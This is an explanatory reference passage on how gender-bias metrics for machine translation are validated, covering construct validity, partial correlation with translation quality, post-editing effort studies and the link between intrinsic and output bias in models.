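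Research on reward models, which developers train to predict which AI responses people will prefer, offers some evidence against blaming human preferences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of these models on English sentences about occupations and found that six leaned male, four leaned female and six had no detectable lean. If human preference data consistently favoured men, more of the models should have leaned male. Translation ratings could still be different, since the reward models scored English text, where most nouns have no gender.

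A metric could also learn a masculine preference from raters who have none. Currey and colleagues had a native German speaker check translations of the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence when their automatic quality scores differed. Most pairs did differ in quality, in parts of the sentence unrelated to gender, and the differences were larger when the masculine version was better. If systems often translate sentences about women less well, fair raters will give those translations lower scores. A metric trained on these ratings might then associate feminine endings with poor quality and score correct feminine translations too low.

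Researchers could test this directly by having people rate the paired translations that Zaranis and colleagues used, showing each rater only one version of a sentence so that the purpose isn't obvious. If raters scored the masculine versions higher, the human ratings would need correcting before anyone used them to validate a metric.

### Reporting each gender separately

Separate scores for each gender are necessary but not sufficient. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021) proposes reporting the difference in recall between masculine and feminine items alongside WinoMT's overall accuracy. This difference would reveal a system that nearly always uses the masculine, but in the constructed example it would also show the false gap of 9.6 points, because it is calculated from the metric's own labels.

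The validation therefore has to be split by gender too. For both feminine and masculine items, researchers need to report separately how often the metric accepts correct forms and wrong ones. They also need to report figures for neutral items, because a metric can treat the two genders alike and still penalize neutral wording. In German, for example, MetricX 24 XL's feminine-to-masculine ratio was 0.999, but its neutral-to-gendered ratio was 0.988.

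Researchers can check a quality metric for gender bias by scoring human translations of comparable quality in each gender and seeing whether the scores differ. This check helps interpret results such as those in *FairTranslate* (2025), where the quality metrics BLEU and COMET both scored English–French translations highest for male items and lowest for inclusive ones. The agreement between the metrics doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the translation systems, since both metrics could score inclusive French too low.

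Splitting the results by gender requires enough examples of each. With 100 correct feminine forms and 100 correct masculine ones, a study would usually detect the difference between acceptance rates of 85% and 97%. With 25 of each, it would usually miss the difference. A random sample of a system's output may contain very few correct feminine forms if the system rarely produces them, so researchers should choose the number of items for each gender in advance.

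## Does a validated bias score reflect harm to the people affected?

Checking a gender-bias metric against human annotators shows only whether it reproduces their labels. A metric could match every label and still be a poor guide to harm, because the labels may not capture the kind of bias that matters, or the bias they capture may not harm anyone.

### What the labels stand for

Social scientists often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these constructs and measure something observable in their place. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers reflect the construct they are supposed to measure.

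*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to software, including an example from American healthcare. Some programs choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one such program, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Comparing the predictions with patients' actual costs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the predictions could be accurate about costs and wrong about needs.

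Correlating a metric with human labels tests what Jacobs and Wallach call convergent validity, which is agreement with an established measure of the same construct. They warn that such agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is valid. Two programs that predict reoffending will probably give similar scores if both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

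Gender bias is a construct too, and one set of correct labels can support opposite conclusions about it. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, used WinoMT to test systems translating from English into Czech, German, Polish and Russian. For Polish, the metric's labels matched human ones in 98.8% of the sampled translations. Here are two of the Polish systems:

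| System | Gender accuracy (%) | Masculine F1 minus feminine F1 | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-Transformer | 69.8 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| zlabs-nlp | 46.1 | 50.3 | 4.3 |

zlabs-nlp looks far more biased on the first two scores and far less biased on the stereotype gap. A system that always writes the masculine has no stereotype gap, because it gets male receptionists right as often as male doctors, and female nurses wrong as often as female doctors. Which system is worse depends on whether a researcher is more concerned about women disappearing from translations or appearing only in stereotypical jobs, and more annotation can't settle that.

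### Does the score partly measure general quality?

Jacobs and Wallach also describe discriminant validity, which a measure lacks if it tracks something else more closely than it should. For gender metrics, that something else is most likely to be general translation quality. Kocmi and colleagues found a Pearson's r of 0.66 between gender accuracy and BLEU across the WMT 2020 systems.

That figure pools four languages, so it mixes differences between systems with differences between languages. In Russian, for example, the analysis software couldn't determine the gender of about 13% of the people mentioned. The metric counted these cases as errors, and every Russian system scored below 50%. BLEU scores aren't comparable across languages either. A separate coefficient for each language would show more clearly how closely gender accuracy tracks translation quality.

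If better systems get both gender and everything else right more often, a gender metric may correlate with human bias scores partly because both follow quality. Partial correlation estimates what would remain among systems of equal quality. With M for the metric, H for the human bias scores and Q for quality:

r_MH·Q = (r_MH − r_MQ × r_HQ) / √( (1 − r_MQ²)(1 − r_HQ²) )

Suppose a metric has an r of 0.70 with human bias scores and 0.66 with quality, and the human bias scores have an r of 0.80 with quality. Then:

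r_MH·Q = (0.70 − 0.66 × 0.80) / √( (1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.80²) ) ≈ 0.38

Controlling for translation quality removes nearly half of the correlation between the bias metric and the human scores. If the human scores correlated with quality at only r = 0.40, the partial correlation would be 0.63, and quality would explain little of the original correlation. Researchers therefore need all three pairwise correlations among the metric, the human scores and quality, but validation studies of gender metrics usually report only one.

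Adjusting for BLEU leaves some of the influence of translation quality in place, because BLEU measures quality only roughly. It can also remove part of what the bias metric is meant to detect, because a wrong gender lowers BLEU too. Kocmi and colleagues reduced this overlap by calculating BLEU on WMT's ordinary test set instead of the WinoMT sentences. The adjusted correlation is also very imprecise when few systems are compared. For 13 systems, a partial correlation of 0.38 has a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.78.

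### How much work does a biased translation cause?

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, people only evaluated output. They therefore measured the burden that bias places on the person who has to correct it.

Eighty-eight participants edited Google Translate's translations of English sentences into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. Each translation in a 250-sentence sample went to two participants, one who made the people in it feminine and another who made them masculine. Each participant edited about 15 sentences for each gender, and none knew the purpose of the study. They were told to correct gender and otherwise fix only essential errors.

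Some sentences came from MT-GenEval and didn't state the person's gender, such as one about an assistant professor called Hatoyama. Others did, and Google Translate received separate English versions of these about a woman and a man. A third sample, from MuST-SHE, had speakers of unstated gender talking about themselves.

The researchers recorded editing time and HTER, the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the original output into the participant's version. In the table, F is feminine and M is masculine.

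| Sample | Time, F (h:min) | Time, M (h:min) | Edits, F | Edits, M | Sentences edited, F | Sentences edited, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender unstated | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender unstated | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unstated | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 | 93 |
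| German, gender unstated | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender unstated, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 | 64 |

(The published table prints 5.47 for masculine edits in German, but only 2.54 fits its percentages and its average.)

Feminine versions took more work in every sample, including the one where the English stated the gender. According to the paper, they took twice as long on average and needed four times as many edits. The bottom row of the table gives ratios of 2.2 for time and 3.2 for edits, while averaging the six separate ratios gives 2.7 and 3.9. The paper's summary therefore combines the lower figure for time with the higher one for edits.

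The difference in edits between feminine and masculine versions is more dependable than the ratio. Two groups of professionals, one paid and one unpaid, edited the same 125 Italian sentences. The feminine versions needed 12.8 more edits per 100 words than the masculine ones in the paid group and 11.9 more in the unpaid group. The ratios varied more, from 3.6 in the paid group to 6.0 in the unpaid group, because the masculine versions needed so few edits that a small change in their number changed the ratio a lot.

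The recorded gap is probably too large, because sentences that needed no editing counted as zero seconds even though someone had to read them, and most of these were in the masculine condition. If reading each one took ten seconds, editing in the feminine condition would have taken about 1.5 times as long on average instead of 2.2, which is still nearly an hour of extra work per 250 sentences.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of the professional Italian editing, based on a full rate of €0.09 per English word and an average sample of 5,629 words. Under one common scheme, translators charge 35% of the full rate for texts that need up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for those that need 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.92 edits per 100 words and would cost €202.63 to edit, while the masculine ones averaged 4.60 and would cost €177.30. Under a flat rate, both would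 cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work on the feminine versions unpaid.

The evidence for extra work is much stronger than the evidence for a higher price. The €25 difference depends heavily on the price bands, because 10.92 is only just above the threshold. If the translator priced the three Italian samples separately, two of them would cost the same in either gender.

### Do automatic scores predict the extra work?

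For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues also scored the output against a feminine and a masculine reference and took the difference. They did this with BLEU, COMET and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. They then correlated these gaps with the gaps in human effort:

| Feminine–masculine gap in | r with gap in edits | r with gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.19 | −0.18 |
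| COMET | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| TER | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Human edits | | 0.54 |

The coefficients for BLEU and COMET should be negative, because higher scores mean better translations. They are very weak: a BLEU gap explains less than 4% of the variation in extra edits. Within single samples, the correlation between BLEU and edits ranged from −0.44 in Spanish to 0.19 in German, where it had the wrong sign. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that existing measures of gender bias may not reliably reflect harm to users.

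The study shows that a sentence's BLEU gap is nearly useless for predicting how much extra work that sentence will cause. One likely reason is that BLEU counts sequences of up to four words. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to ten such sequences, so a wrong ending on that word can spoil ten matches if the surrounding words match the reference, but only one if they don't. An editor makes one correction in either case.

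The human figures are also noisy for single sentences. Different people edited the feminine and masculine versions, so each gap includes any difference between the two editors, which weakens the correlation. Even the gaps in editing time and number of edits, which were measured in the same sessions, correlated with each other at only r = 0.54.

Averaging over a whole sample removes much of this noise, and the automatic scores then look considerably better. The table gives the averages for the professional editors, with every gap shown as a positive number.

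| Sample | BLEU gap | TER gap | Gap in human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2.04 | 2.03 | 3.01 |
| Italian, speaker's gender unstated | 6.36 | 5.20 | 4.91 |
| Italian, gender unstated | 9.17 | 8.26 | 11.04 |
| Spanish, gender unstated | 11.03 | 8.23 | 9.12 |
| German, gender unstated | 10.23 | 8.12 | 13.08 |

Across these five samples, the BLEU gap correlates with the gap in edits (r of about 0.87) and the gap in time (0.62). (These figures and the other comparisons between samples below are this reference's calculations.) Five points are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from about −0.06 to 0.99. But the averages do not support the claim that automatic scores fail to reflect the disparity.

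TER and HTER both count edits per 100 words, so their gaps can also be compared in absolute terms. The average gap is 6.4 for TER and 8.2 for human edits. Savoldi and colleagues consider the automatic gaps small because they compare percentages, which reach at most 27% for TER but as much as 515% for professional edits. TER also counts every harmless difference in wording from the reference, so even the masculine versions start at about 42 edits per 100 words, while human editors needed only about 4. The same number of extra edits is therefore a much smaller percentage of the TER score.

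The study can't show whether gender accuracy ranks systems by the work they cause, because it tested only Google Translate and didn't calculate gender accuracy. There is some reason to expect that it would. Each word with the wrong gender needs roughly one correction, so when the source leaves gender unstated:

Extra feminine edits per 100 words ≈ gendered words per 100 words × (masculine share − feminine share)

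Suppose 90% of the gendered words in Google Translate's output were masculine, the proportion Lee and colleagues found for two language models. In the Italian sample with unstated gender, the references average 2.38 gendered words and the output averages 17 words, or 14 gendered words per 100. The formula gives 14 × 0.8 = 11.2 extra edits, and the editors made 11.0. It also comes close for the other professional samples with unstated gender:

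| Sample | Predicted extra edits | Actual extra edits |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender unstated | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| Italian, speaker's gender unstated | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Spanish, gender unstated | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| German, gender unstated | 12.3 | 13.1 |

This check is rough because the 90% is an assumption, but it suggests that a simple count of masculine and feminine words could predict editing work quite well on average. It also shows that a bias score alone doesn't measure that work, since the same masculine share causes more than twice as much extra editing in the first sample, which has more gendered words, as in the second. Similarly, a woman would have more to correct in a biography of herself than in a text that seldom mentions her.

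To test gender accuracy properly, researchers would need to repeat the editing on several systems' translations of the same sentences. Each professional editor cost the study €50 before tax, including agency recruitment, and each MT-GenEval sample with unstated gender needed 14 editors. Testing ten systems in one language would therefore cost about €7,000 before tax, which is affordable for a metric that many researchers rely on.

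Editing effort reflects only the errors that somebody notices and corrects. A woman who can't read Italian may send out a biography that describes her as a man, and her editing effort would be zero. The study also left out non-binary and neutral forms. Its figures describe Google Translate in 2024, so a user who can ask a newer system for a feminine translation may have less to correct.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its output

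Savoldi and colleagues compare their result with an earlier debate about whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its output. Much of that debate concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. For example, a test called WEAT measures whether career words are closer to male words than to female ones.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made embeddings more or less biased, then used them to train programs that detect hate speech or work out which person a pronoun refers to. WEAT scores didn't reliably correlate with bias in these programs. The clearest exception was a moderate correlation for the pronoun programs trained on word2vec embeddings.

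The choice of words partly explains the weak correlation between WEAT and the pronoun test. WEAT's standard lists cover subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test is about jobs. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison with job titles from the pronoun test. Spearman's ρ rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, ρ stayed low even with matched words, between −0.14 and 0.33.

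Despite the high correlation, Katô and Miyao advise against replacing the pronoun test with WEAT. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero could still produce a gap of about 0.1 in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so a researcher who relied on WEAT would wrongly conclude that this bias was gone.

Results for language models are similarly mixed. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models and found that internal and output measures didn't necessarily correlate, even after correction for mismatches between them. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation fell to r² = 0.025 when the researchers calculated the internal measure on a different dataset.

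*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations, at least 0.94 for gender, but defines internal bias differently. It compares a model's next-word predictions with its answers to multiple-choice questions, using the same sentences and the same bias score. Each coefficient is calculated across 40 occupations within one model, so it shows that the same occupations remain biased in the same direction, not that a model with more internal bias gives more biased answers. The amount of bias can change a great deal. On unambiguous sentences, for example, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3%.

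In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether associations affect decisions in eight newer models. The models guessed social status from Chilean surnames, then scored applicants who were identical except for their surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than any other model, but hardly favoured applicants who had them. Across the eight models, the correlation between strength of association and favouritism was 0.20, with a 95% interval of about −0.59 to 0.79. The study shows that a strong association need not affect decisions, but eight models are too few to establish the general relationship.

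A translation system can also represent gender internally without using it. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* trained a classifier to detect a speaker's gender from a model's internal states. The classifier's success correlated with how well models translated gender, but some translations were wrong even when the classifier was right.

Changing part of a model and observing its translations is a more direct test than correlating two scores. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) disabled a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on other words in a sentence. This disrupted feminine forms but left masculine ones largely unaffected, which is good evidence that the models use those components to produce feminine forms.
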